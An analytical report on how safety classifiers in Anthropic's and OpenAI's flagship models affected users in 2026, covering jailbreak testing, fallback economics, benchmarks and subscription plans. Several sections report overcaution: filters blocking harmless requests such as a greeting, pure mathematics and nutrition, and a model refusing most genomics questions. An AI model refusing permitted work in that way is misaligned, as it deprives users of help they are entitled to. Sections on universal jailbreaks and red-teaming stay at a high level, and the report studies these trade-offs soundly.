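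Fable 5.2 blocks less again, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as robust as those of 5.1. Combined with the 85% cut in biology blocks from August, its 40% cut would mean that Fable 5.2 blocks about 9% as many biology requests as Fable 5 did in June (0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09). This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two cuts at different times and users may have changed what they ask. The percentage cuts also don't show what share of sessions the classifiers interrupt now.

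These changes make old test results hard to use. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score measured with the classifiers on can change, since Anthropic can retune them at any time. The results from seconds0, for instance, were probably out of date within two months.

### How well the safeguards held up

Some security specialists expected very little of Fable's safeguards. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told Information Age that safeguards on language models fail against even the laziest attacker (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*).

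The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable on realistic multi-step hacking tasks, and it handed every turn to Opus 4.8. An outside partner of Anthropic sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Anthropic reported at launch that a bug bounty with more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the safeguards from before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

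Determined experts are harder to stop. The UK AI Security Institute made partial progress within days, and in the week of the launch researchers at Amazon made the report that led to the July classifier. The research systems followed a similar pattern. For the design with two classifiers in sequence, testers in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks after substantial effort. A thousand hours of testing without a break is therefore good evidence that a classifier will stop casual attackers, but much weaker evidence that it will stop a government with a full-time team.

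Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them so slow and expensive to find that it can detect attempts before they succeed. In September it reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI uses a similar mix of safeguards but relies less on a substitute model. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

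Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably. It also added misuse protections and monitoring that can stop activity in progress. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, so the two companies differ mainly in their safeguards outside the model.

The checks also differ in what they look for. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards to catch both users misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A harmless job can therefore trigger them if the user's request looks like an attack or if the model does something on its own that looks suspicious. Notebookcheck warned users that the checks could then slow, pause or stop the task.

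The companies' classifiers have also used a conversation's topic differently. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier systems began with a fast classifier that checked whether a conversation was about a sensitive subject such as biology. If it was, a second classifier that used more compute analyzed it in more detail. Fable's original filter sent almost everything in biology straight to the weaker model. OpenAI's method should let more harmless questions reach the flagship, provided the second classifier is good at distinguishing them from harmful ones.

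When the checks go wrong, a ChatGPT user may have to wait or may lose the task, while a Claude user still gets an answer from Opus.

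## How much is a flagship worth once a classifier restricts it?

When a classifier blocks some of a user's requests to the flagship and a weaker model answers them instead, the user is in effect buying a mixture of the two models. For most people the mixture is nearly as good as the flagship, because the classifier blocks little of their work. A biologist may get the weaker model almost every time, and from July 2026 could probably do better with another developer's model.

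### The break-even share

Suppose the flagship is worth F to a user, the fallback model O and a rival's model R. If a share p of the user's work falls back, the restricted flagship is worth

(1 − p)F + pO

Fallback costs the user F − O, but only on the blocked work. Switching to the rival costs F − R on all of it. The user therefore does better with the rival once

p > (F − R) / (F − O)

The right-hand side is the break-even share, which depends on where the rival stands between the fallback and the flagship. If the rival is exactly halfway, the user should switch once more than half the work goes to the fallback. If the rival is nearly as good as the flagship, the user should switch even when only a small share does.

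Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists July scores from version 4.1 of the index: 59.9 for Fable 5, 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.7 for Opus 4.8. The break-even share, at which Fable 5 with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 matches Sol, is (59.9 − 58.9) / (59.9 − 55.7), or about 24%. Someone with 5% of their work falling back gets the equivalent of 59.7 points, still more than Sol's score, but that drops to 57.8 if half of their work falls back.

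This slightly understates Fable, because the 59.9 includes some answers from Opus. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June with the fallback on, about 8% of the index's tasks fell back to Opus. If the same share fell back on version 4.1, Fable without its classifiers would have scored about 60.3, and the break-even share would be about 30%.

Neither figure is precise. The 24% would fall to zero if Sol's true score were one point higher and rise to 48% if it were one point lower. The calculation is more useful for showing which factors matter than for deciding when to cancel a subscription.

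A customer can also use both models and send only the blocked requests to Sol. Compared with using Fable alone, this gains p(R − O), which is 0.16 points for the person with 5% fallback and 1.6 points for the person with 50%. A second subscription is probably a waste of money for the first person but might be well worth it for the second.

### How new models changed the calculation

When Fable 5 came out, OpenAI's best model on the index was GPT-5.5, which scored slightly below Opus 4.8. On these scores, even a user whose every request fell back to Opus had no reason to switch to OpenAI. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above Opus, which gave heavily blocked users a reason to switch even though Anthropic's classifier hadn't become any worse.

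The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis (2026) in June, OpenAI's list in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) on 1 September, and a later version of the index reported by The Code. Artificial Analysis changed the tests between versions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Time (2026) | Anthropic's flagship | Fallback | OpenAI's best model | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5: 60 | Opus 4.8: 56 | GPT-5.5: 55 | None, since the fallback also beats the rival |
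| July | Fable 5: 59.9 | Opus 4.8: 55.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 58.9 | 24% |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: 66 | Opus 5: 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 | None, since the fallback also beats the rival |
| After GPT-6 Astra's release | Fable 5.1: 53 | Opus 5: 51 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | About 0% |

The September figure applies only to requests that went to Opus 5, because Anthropic still sent some to Opus 4.8. The zero in the last row is also uncertain, because both 53s are rounded. If the real difference were half a point, the break-even share would be about a quarter.

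As the fallback, Opus 5 made the restricted flagship more valuable without changing what the classifier blocked. But a developer can't improve the fallback very far, because sending blocked virology requests to a model as good as Fable at virology wouldn't protect anybody.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was another alternative. It scored 57 in July, one point above Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The break-even share of blocked questions against Kimi was about 75%, so a specialist with nearly every question blocked could have done better with Kimi.

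Anthropic's own Opus 5 soon competed with Fable 5 as well. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5 a score of 61 in July, one point more than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, in *The Batch*, notes that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those subjects. From then until Fable 5.1 arrived in September, most biologists had little reason to pay for Fable and could stop using it without leaving Anthropic.

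By November the two companies' flagships were close again. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level on the model capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research group. Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked much less than Fable 5's had, but with a rival this close, users had less reason to tolerate the remaining blocks.

### What the scores leave out

Few people's work resembles the mix of tests in the index, so index points don't measure how much a model is worth to them. In version 4.1, office tasks made up 20% of the score, programming in a command line 16%, customer service for a bank 14%, and a set of very hard academic questions called Humanity's Last Exam 12%. The break-even share also changes a lot from test to test.

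For the office tasks alone, OpenAI lists Elo ratings, which come from comparing the models' work in pairs. The ratings are 1,760 for Fable 5, 1,748 for Sol and 1,600 for Opus 4.8, which gives a break-even share of only 7%. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software projects, Fable scored 80%, Opus 69.2% and Sol 64.6%, so the fallback alone would have been better than Sol. But on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Sol beat Fable by 80 to 77.2, so a programmer guided by that test should have switched to Sol even if none of their requests were blocked. Programmers would learn more from trying both models on some of their own code than from any of these numbers.

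A gap in points is also a poor measure of the difference in money, since a model that finishes a job may be worth far more than one that gets 90% of the way. However, the break-even share is a ratio of two gaps. If every point were worth ten times as much, F − R and F − O would both grow tenfold and the share would stay the same. It changes only if a point is worth more in one gap than in the other.

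Price matters too, and in July it favoured OpenAI. Fable 5 cost Artificial Analysis $3.25 per task in June. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) puts Sol at $1.04. An API customer therefore paid about $2.20 more per task for Fable 5's one extra index point, even with no fallbacks. For a subscriber, the higher cost means the allowance runs out sooner.

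Models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to do the same work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same price per token, but OpenAI reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI chose which tests to advertise, so 5% is probably not typical.

The formula also counts a fallback only as a slightly worse answer. In practice the user may have to reword the question, check the weaker model's work or restart a long task. If this extra work is equivalent to losing another c points on each blocked task, the break-even share becomes (F − R) / (F − O + c). With the July scores, setting c equal to the gap between Fable and Opus would halve the share from 24% to 12%. If blocked API requests return no answer, O is zero for them and the break-even share drops below 2%.

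Leaving Claude also has drawbacks. An individual programmer can try a rival in an afternoon, and Mowshowitz thinks habit is the main thing that keeps such users from switching. A company with contracts, staff training and software built around Claude has more to lose.

The rival's model has filters too, so R should be lower for anyone who would trigger them. OpenAI said that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models. It acknowledged that they would interfere with some harmless work, and it gave users an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, which is a form of fallback that takes an extra click. Axios reported that with the later GPT-6 Astra, users of ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a flagged action before the work continued, while a flagged task in the API would stop.

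These filters nearly eliminated the advantage of switching for security work. In OpenAI's own testing, Sol answered only 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The two companies differed much more on biology.

### Why published scores can mislead

At launch Anthropic mostly advertised the abilities of the underlying model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, pointed out in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the public would not necessarily get those scores, because some of the test questions would go to Opus. The size of the difference depends on the test:

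| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.1% | 92.6% | 92% |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 84–93% | Tasks blocked | 79–88% |

The classifiers barely lowered Fable's score on SWE-Bench Pro. On GPQA Diamond, Fable lost most of the small lead that the underlying model had over Opus. By the formula, a fallback share of about 3% would explain the loss on SWE-Bench Pro, and about 70% would explain the loss on GPQA Diamond. The 70% is only a rough guess, because the loss amounts to about three of the test's 198 questions.

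The clearest example is ProgramBench, whose tasks Fable's classifiers blocked, according to Mowshowitz. A customer who saw Mythos's results and bought Fable for this kind of programming would have got roughly Opus's results, about five points below Mythos's, from a model with twice Opus's token price.

OpenAI left Fable out of its chart for GeneBench Pro, a test of long analyses in genomics, because Fable refused most of the questions. Sol scored 28.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 16%. Leaving Fable out may have made it look worse than it was, since a customer with fallback switched on would still have got Opus's answers. But a geneticist in July was probably choosing between Fable with fallback, at close to 16%, and Sol, at 28.7%. That is a much bigger loss than you would expect from the four index points between Fable and Opus.

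A score measured with the fallback on better reflects what users get, but it is still an average across tasks that trigger the fallback at different rates. In June, 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam triggered it. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) found that only 2% of its office tasks did. At 2%, a user loses less than a tenth of an index point.

Mowshowitz argues that answers from Opus should count towards Fable's score, because that is the product people can buy. He also wants Anthropic to publish results for both Fable and Mythos on every test, along with the share of tasks that the safeguards affected. This seems right, since a biologist could then look up the tests closest to her own work and ignore the average.

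### What users found

Most of the first-hand reports come from the three days after Fable 5's launch in June, before Anthropic suspended it. People are also more likely to post about an absurd block than about normal use. The reports show what kinds of work went wrong, but not how often.

The restrictions affected people in biology and medicine most, and Mowshowitz collected many of their complaints. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, lost access to Fable while trying to build a website about cancer mutations. Brian Heligman found that Claude's memory of earlier conversations contained so much biotechnology that Fable was unusable. It switched to Opus even when he asked whether it would answer any of his questions. Kris Barnes, who works in biotechnology, stopped using Fable for work and used it for art projects instead. Another user couldn't ask about nutrition or prepare for a doctor's appointment,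 but said that Fable was more helpful than Opus when a question got through.

Some blocked prompts had little or no connection to biology. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies the long-term future, triggered a fallback with a paper about the ethics of spreading life through space, apparently because it mentioned bacterial spores. The economist Robin Hanson was switched to Opus after asking why salaried government employees would be loyal to voters rather than to their bosses. Kevin Lacker was also switched after asking a question in pure mathematics, and one user reported a block after typing "hi". Unutmaz thought the word "cancer" had caused his block, but the classifiers also check answers, so a single word was probably not the whole explanation.

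In June, Fable's safeguards essentially prevented its use for cybersecurity, according to Ethan Mollick, a professor who had early access and wrote about it in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. They also affected his other projects, since the faintest hint of a security problem could switch the work to Opus, which he said "happens way too often". He still considered Fable a real leap over every earlier model he had used. It worked for nine and a half hours on software for comparing human and AI judgements. He had Fable correct some errors and omissions he found, but he spent only an hour with the results and expected that some bugs remained.

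AI researchers had a different problem. The hidden safeguard against developing rival models weakened Fable's answers, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or Anthropic had made Fable worse at it, so nobody could work out a fallback share.

Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable in his own profession. He praised Anthropic for switching to a visible classifier within two days but said this did not fully restore the lost trust. According to Mowshowitz, the new version also gave API customers an error for requests it flagged, rather than an answer from Opus. Researchers in other parts of machine learning had better results, and one found Fable clearly better than Opus at designing experiments for models other than language models.

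Most programmers had much more to gain. Every, a publication that tests AI tools, gave Fable 91 out of 100 on its test of senior engineering work, compared with 63 for Opus 4.8 and 62 for GPT-5.5. A programmer known as Taelin had spent days trying to speed up software with other models. In two hours, Fable made one of his tests run nearly 19 times as fast and found a serious bug in his own code, though he had not finished checking the work when he wrote about it. Mowshowitz rarely triggered the classifiers himself. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called the safeguards "a little too trigger happy" but thought Fable was a major step forward.

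One user, Sauers, deleted thousands of lines that mentioned biology so that Fable would work on the rest. This probably shows both how bad the filter was and how much better Fable was than Opus, since nobody would go to that trouble for a model that was only slightly better.

### When OpenAI's new flagship was less useful than the old one

The same thing happened at OpenAI in November, this time between two generations of its own model. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at finding and exploiting software flaws, but OpenAI acknowledged that the newer model was less useful for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

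Infobae reports figures from OpenAI's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards. In one internal test, models tried to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Even GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, reached 50.5%. But in an outside test, the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz.

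OpenAI responded by making both new models refuse more requests for high-risk help, partly because the models had become easier to jailbreak in early tests. It accepted that the change would limit some legitimate research into software flaws.

A rough measure of a model's value for security work is its success rate in the Chrome test multiplied by the share of requests it answers, counting a refusal as worth nothing. By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra is less useful than GPT-6 Astra only if it answers less than 59% as many requests (31.5 / 53.5). Real security work includes many tasks unlike this test, so the true figure could be quite different. But if the test is a fair guide to the models' abilities, the new defaults would have to block a lot of permitted work to outweigh the increase in success rate.

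When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it argued that blocking too much creates its own security risk, because defenders can't test and repair their systems, while attackers use other models. By tightening the defaults in November, OpenAI chose to accept more of that risk. This is consistent with its earlier argument, since a model that is much better at writing exploits may justify more refusals.

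Vetted access lets some defenders bypass the default restrictions, but at launch OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to a small, separately approved group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that, even before then, some security researchers complained that the limits on OpenAI's ordinary programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

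### Did customers leave?

The only evidence that safeguards drove customers to a rival is anecdotal. The most specific account comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the research company SemiAnalysis. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Patel wrote just after Fable 5's launch that OpenAI's share of usage had grown the previous day relative to Anthropic's. He said several heavy users at SemiAnalysis had tried Fable, got refusals that made no sense to them, and were annoyed enough to try OpenAI's Codex seriously. They now preferred Codex to Opus 4.8.

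One day's usage is very weak evidence, and Patel gave no figures for how much usage changed. It could have changed for many other reasons, and the suspension soon afterwards cut off everyone's access to Fable, including people who had never triggered a classifier. Later comparisons would also have to separate the effect of the filters from the effects of price, usage limits and the release of GPT-5.6.

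The index scores would not have predicted the switch. In June, Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, so by that measure a blocked user lost nothing by staying. The SemiAnalysis users seem to have left because an irritating block made them try an alternative they had been ignoring, and they liked it. If that is common, a false positive can hurt a developer much more than the difference in quality between two answers would suggest.

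A biomedical user called Aithren also got tired of being sent to Opus and said they were unlikely to return unless Anthropic fixed the problem. Others complained about the classifiers but kept using Fable. Better evidence would compare how many biologists and security workers left with how many customers left in fields the classifiers rarely affect. Total usage shares could miss the effect, because someone who sends only blocked questions to a rival is still an Anthropic customer.

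## Which plans include the flagship, and did rivals change that?

In December 2026, a $20 subscription included some use of OpenAI's flagship but none of Anthropic's flagship, Fable. Anthropic had intended to remove Fable from every plan in June. Competition from OpenAI is probably the main reason Anthropic kept Fable in its $100 and $200 plans, but it has not led Anthropic to restore the model to the $20 plan.

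### The plans in December 2026

The table combines Anthropic's terms for Fable with prices from Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* lists the ChatGPT plans that include GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* gives the Pro prices. The ChatGPT limits come from OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex*, which covers the September version of the model.

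| Plan | Monthly price | Does it include the flagship? | Limit on the flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free | $0 | No | – |
| Claude Pro | $20 ($17 if paid annually) | No, but subscribers can buy usage credits | Whatever they pay for |
| Claude Max | $100 | Yes | Half of a weekly limit that is 5 times Pro's |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Yes | Half of a weekly limit that is 10 times Pro's |
| Claude Team | Per seat | Premium seats only; standard seats need credits | Half of the seat's weekly limit |
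| Claude Enterprise | By contract | Yes, at API prices; older contracts follow the Team rules | Depends on the contract |
| ChatGPT Free and Go | $0 and $8 | No | – |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes, in Work and Codex | About 5 to 45 messages per five hours |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Yes | The plan's whole allowance, with no five-hour limit |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | By contract | Yes, if the organisation allows it | Depends on the contract |

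On Anthropic's individual plans, general use is proportional to price. Max costs five times as much as Pro and has five times the weekly limit, and Ultra doubles both. Access to Fable isn't proportional to price. Five Pro subscriptions would cost as much as one Max subscription and include the same total use, but they wouldn't include Fable.

OpenAI puts its flagship in a cheaper plan but restricts where subscribers can use it. Plus subscribers get Astra for long tasks in Work and Codex, while their ordinary chats use Sol. Free and Go users get Luna in chat, and they can't buy access to a different model because OpenAI's credits only pay for more use of the models they already have. Anthropic is more flexible, since a Pro subscriber who needs Fable for one afternoon can pay for only that use.

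Google's newest model was harder to get than either. Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Gemini 4 Carbon was still in limited release on 9 November. Google had given it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and most developers had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead. Google and xAI, which makes Grok, had already reserved their best systems for expensive plans in 2025. Google's AI Ultra cost $249.99 a month and xAI's SuperGrok Heavy cost $300, and each included a slower, stronger mode that the cheaper plans lacked.

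### Why a flat-rate plan rations an expensive model

A subscriber pays nothing extra for one more message, so they have little reason to limit their use. That matters less when people type every request themselves, because they get tired. But an AI agent can work all night, and one person can run several at once.

Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them use $5 worth of computing and the tenth uses $200 worth. The developer collects $200 and spends $245, even though nine of the customers are profitable. Raising the price to $25 would cover the cost, but some of the light users would leave, and the price would have to go up again. Capping each person's use at $60 worth of computing would solve the problem without affecting the nine light users.

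Computing capacity is a separate constraint. A developer can't buy and install thousands of chips in a week, so in the short run a popular model takes hardware away from other models or from research. A weekly limit holds down total use, while a five-hour limit spreads it out, which matters because the developer needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day. OpenAI's Plus subscribers may have both limits and need some allowance left under each. At busy times, Anthropic gives Max and Ultra subscribers priority over Pro.

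Developers also have a commercial reason to keep the flagship out of cheap plans. Economists call this practice versioning. A company sells several grades of a product so that customers sort themselves by how much they are willing to pay. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit used this idea to explain why some railways ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs were cheap, but passengers who could afford second class would have stopped paying for it if third class had been comfortable.

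The same logic limits what a developer can charge for its top plan. Suppose an engineer would pay up to $60 a month for an everyday model and up to $200 for plenty of flagship use. A $20 plan with only the everyday model leaves her $40 better off (60 − 20). She will choose the top plan only if it leaves her at least as well off, so the developer can charge her up to $160 for it. If the developer adds some flagship use to the $20 plan, making it worth $120 to her, that plan leaves her $100 better off, and the most she will pay for the top plan falls to $100.

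A rival can have the same effect. If another company's $20 plan includes a model worth $150 to her, that plan would leave her $130 better off, so she would pay at most $70 for the original developer's top plan. The developer then has to cut the price or add more to the plan.

Every answer from a flagship model uses expensive hardware, so a developer that leaves the flagship out of a cheap plan may also be saving computing capacity.

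OpenAI's Ultrafast option is a clearer case of versioning. It makes Astra answer faster but uses up a subscriber's allowance at eight times the normal rate. When OpenAI introduced it in September, the $500 plan was the only individual plan that included it, and $200 subscribers could not get it even by paying for credits. Hardwareluxx reports that by November the $200 plan included Ultrafast for Sol but not for Astra, while API customers could use it with both. A shortage of fast hardware might explain part of this, but OpenAI still sold the same service by the token through its API.

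### What $20 buys by the token

At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, $20 bought 400,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40, it buys 500,000, or several novels' worth of text. Both figures assume that none of the $20 is spent on input tokens, the text the model reads.

Financial Express' *Claude Fable 5’s access to be limited from today* (2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a developer asks Fable to audit a program and plan its repair. The model reads 150,000 tokens and writes 15,000. The job cost $2.25 at the original prices, so $20 paid for eight. It now costs $1.80, so $20 pays for eleven. A Pro subscriber who runs one every few days will roughly double their monthly bill.

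Long conversations can be much worse value because the model has to process the whole history each time the user adds a message. Financial Express warned that a one-word reply at the end of an 800,000-token session could use up $20. That seems too high, since 800,000 input tokens cost $8 at $10 per million. The cost can also be far lower, because developers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less to reuse it. Franzen lists a cached price of $0.20 per million tokens for Fable 5.2, at which the same 800,000 tokens cost 16 cents, compared with $6.40 without the cache. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes or an hour, depending on what the customer pays to store the text, so a user can spend more by pausing for longer than that during a session.

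Anthropic's costs are presumably lower than these prices, but the prices show why the company would worry about a $20 plan with generous access to Fable. Financial Express estimated that a programming team's bill could rise from a few hundred dollars in subscription fees to more than $1,000 per engineer if the team paid by the token.

### Anthropic's plan to remove Fable from subscriptions

Anthropic's two-week launch offer covered the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans and ran until 22 June, after which subscribers might need usage credits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 for general public*. The suspension in June interrupted the offer. Anthropic then set a new deadline and kept moving it:

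| When Anthropic set the terms | Fable stays in plans until | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 22 June | Launch of Fable 5 |
| After Fable's return on 1 July | 7 July | OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 7 July | 12 July | Two days before Sol's general release |
| 12 July | 19 July | Three days after Sol's general release |
| By 18 July | No end date on Max and Team Premium; 19 July on Pro and Team Standard | Sol was in ChatGPT's $20 plan |

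Android Authority (2026) reported the extension of 7 July only hours before Fable was due to leave the plans. Earlier that day, Financial Express had told readers they would now have to pay for Fable by use. It attributed the removal to a lack of computing capacity, citing engineering leads at Anthropic, who said the company wasn't trying to make more money.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, after the US government agreed to lift a hold on it. The $20 Plus plan included Sol, while Free and Go users got only Terra, and only in Work and Codex, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). Quartz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted Sol on cost, telling CNBC that it used tokens 54% more efficiently on programming tasks.

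OpenAI also loosened its usage limits that week. On 12 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro. It would also make Sol use up allowances more slowly and give users a fresh allowance within the hour. Willison (2026) quoted the announcement alongside Anthropic's latest extension and concluded that Anthropic should keep Fable in its plans permanently.

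From 20 July, Anthropic let subscribers to its more expensive plans, Max and Team Premium, use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limit, with no end date. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to buy credits, but first received a one-time $100 credit that they could spend on any model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. The credit was worth five months of Pro fees, or 2 million output tokens from Fable, which would last an occasional user for months and someone running agents perhaps a day or two.

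### Did the limits fall by a third?

Anthropic's weekly limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, returned to their usual level on the day the new terms began, after a temporary offer had raised them by 50%. If the usual limit is 100 units, the offer raised it to 150, and going back to 100 is a fall of a third. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported this as a 33% cut to Anthropic's regular limits. The percentage is right, but "slashes" gives the wrong impression because the higher limits were temporary.

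Half of the limit had also been available for Fable during the offer, so a subscriber's Fable allowance fell from 75 units to 50 when the offer ended. Anyone who had been using all 75 lost a third of their Fable use. But the limit only returned to its normal level, and people who used Fable only outside Claude Code may not have noticed a change. Pro subscribers had a much better reason to complain, since their included Fable use went from half of their limit to nothing.

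### Was competition the reason?

Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that Sol made Anthropic's original plan untenable. He asks why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. July's index scores support him. Without Fable, a Max subscriber's best model would have been Opus 4.8, which scored 3.2 points below the model that came with ChatGPT's $20 plan. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) similarly argues that Opus 4.8 wasn't strong enough to compete alone, especially as cheaper models from Meta, xAI and Chinese developers also improved.

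Willison also thought OpenAI was winning users simply because the repeated deadlines left nobody sure how long they would have Fable. He gives no figures, but the claim seems plausible. A programmer who is about to lose a tool has a good reason to try another, even if the deadline later moves.

The timing mostly fits the idea that competition changed Anthropic's plan. When Anthropic made its original plan in June, OpenAI's best model scored below Opus 4.8, so subscribers who lost Fable had no better model to switch to. The permanent terms came within nine days of Sol's general release.

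Competition explains the extension of 7 July less well, because Sol wasn't out yet. Anthropic may have been preparing for its release, since OpenAI had shown the model to partners in June. But Anthropic could also have been giving subscribers roughly what it had promised them. At launch it had offered them two weeks of Fable, and the suspension ended that after about three days. The first week of July brought the total to about ten days, and extending the offer until 12 July brought it to about fifteen.

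Anthropic blamed unexpectedly high demand for the unsteady rollout, Android Authority reports. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage and that the changes had frustrated users, and it said it was still investing in capacity. High demand explains why the terms kept changing better than it explains the final decision to include Fable in flat-rate plans, because high demand is a reason to remove a model from those plans.

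Anthropic seems to have still been short of hardware in late July and to have given what it had to the subscribers who paid most. On the same day that it made Fable permanent elsewhere, it ended the Claude Code offer and stopped including Fable in Pro, which it would have had little reason to do if it suddenly had plenty of capacity. Willison wondered whether it would have to slow down the training of new models to free up chips. Alternatively, Anthropic may have had more hardware by then. It had said from the beginning that Fable would return to the plans when capacity allowed, so in that case it was carrying out its original plan sooner than expected, not reversing it.

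A better explanation is that Anthropic had learned how much people would use Fable. Willison says the company had wanted to understand demand and its capacity before it committed to keeping the model cheap for subscribers. By mid-July it had a few weeks of data, and may have found that it could sustain Fable use up to half of the weekly limit on the expensive plans. This would also explain the short extensions, and Anthropic might have reached the same terms without Sol.

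None of this evidence comes from inside Anthropic, so it can't settle the question. But capacity and competition can both be part of the answer. Capacity determined how much Fable Anthropic could offer, and Sol gave it a much stronger reason to offer some. Competition is probably why Anthropic committed in July rather than later in the year.

Competition with OpenAI is a poor explanation for what happened to Pro. ChatGPT's $20 plan included Sol, so if Anthropic had been trying to match OpenAI, Pro was the obvious place to do it. Instead, Pro subscribers ended up with nearly the arrangement Anthropic had planned for everyone in June. The terms have stayed the same through Fable 5.1 and 5.2, even though ChatGPT Plus has included a limited amount of Astra since September.

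One reason may be that Pro subscribers got a better Opus. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it matches Fable 5.1 on most work, according to the company's description in Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* (2026). If so, most Pro subscribers had roughly the previous flagship's abilities within three weeks of its release. Anthropic could compete for $20 customers while keeping its most expensive model to sell to those who wanted more.

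### How OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI never proposed removing Astra from its plans, but it rationed the model closely. It announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and enabled it for subscribers over several days. Notebookcheck reported that Sottiaux said a day later that the rollout had reached Plus. OpenAI compensated paying customers for the wait with resets, which restore a used-up allowance. Existing Plus, Pro and Business subscribers got one reset on 3 September and another on 4 September that they could save for later. OpenAI refreshed their limits again on 7 September.

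Engadget listed the allowances at launch:

| Plan | Estimated Astra messages per five hours in Work and Codex | Astra in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Plus ($20) | 5–45 | None |
| Pro ($100) | 25–225 | Part of a shared limit of 50 messages a week |
| Pro ($200) | 100–900 | 200 messages a week |

The $100 plan allowed five times as many messages as Plus for five times the price. The $200 plan allowed twenty times as many for ten times the price, so its subscribers paid half as much per message. OpenAI in effect offered a bulk discount, which Anthropic's plans don't have.

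According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, users on the larger plans, Pro and Business Premium, could spend their whole allowance on Astra. Plus and Business Standard users got a limited amount of Astra use and could then buy credits.

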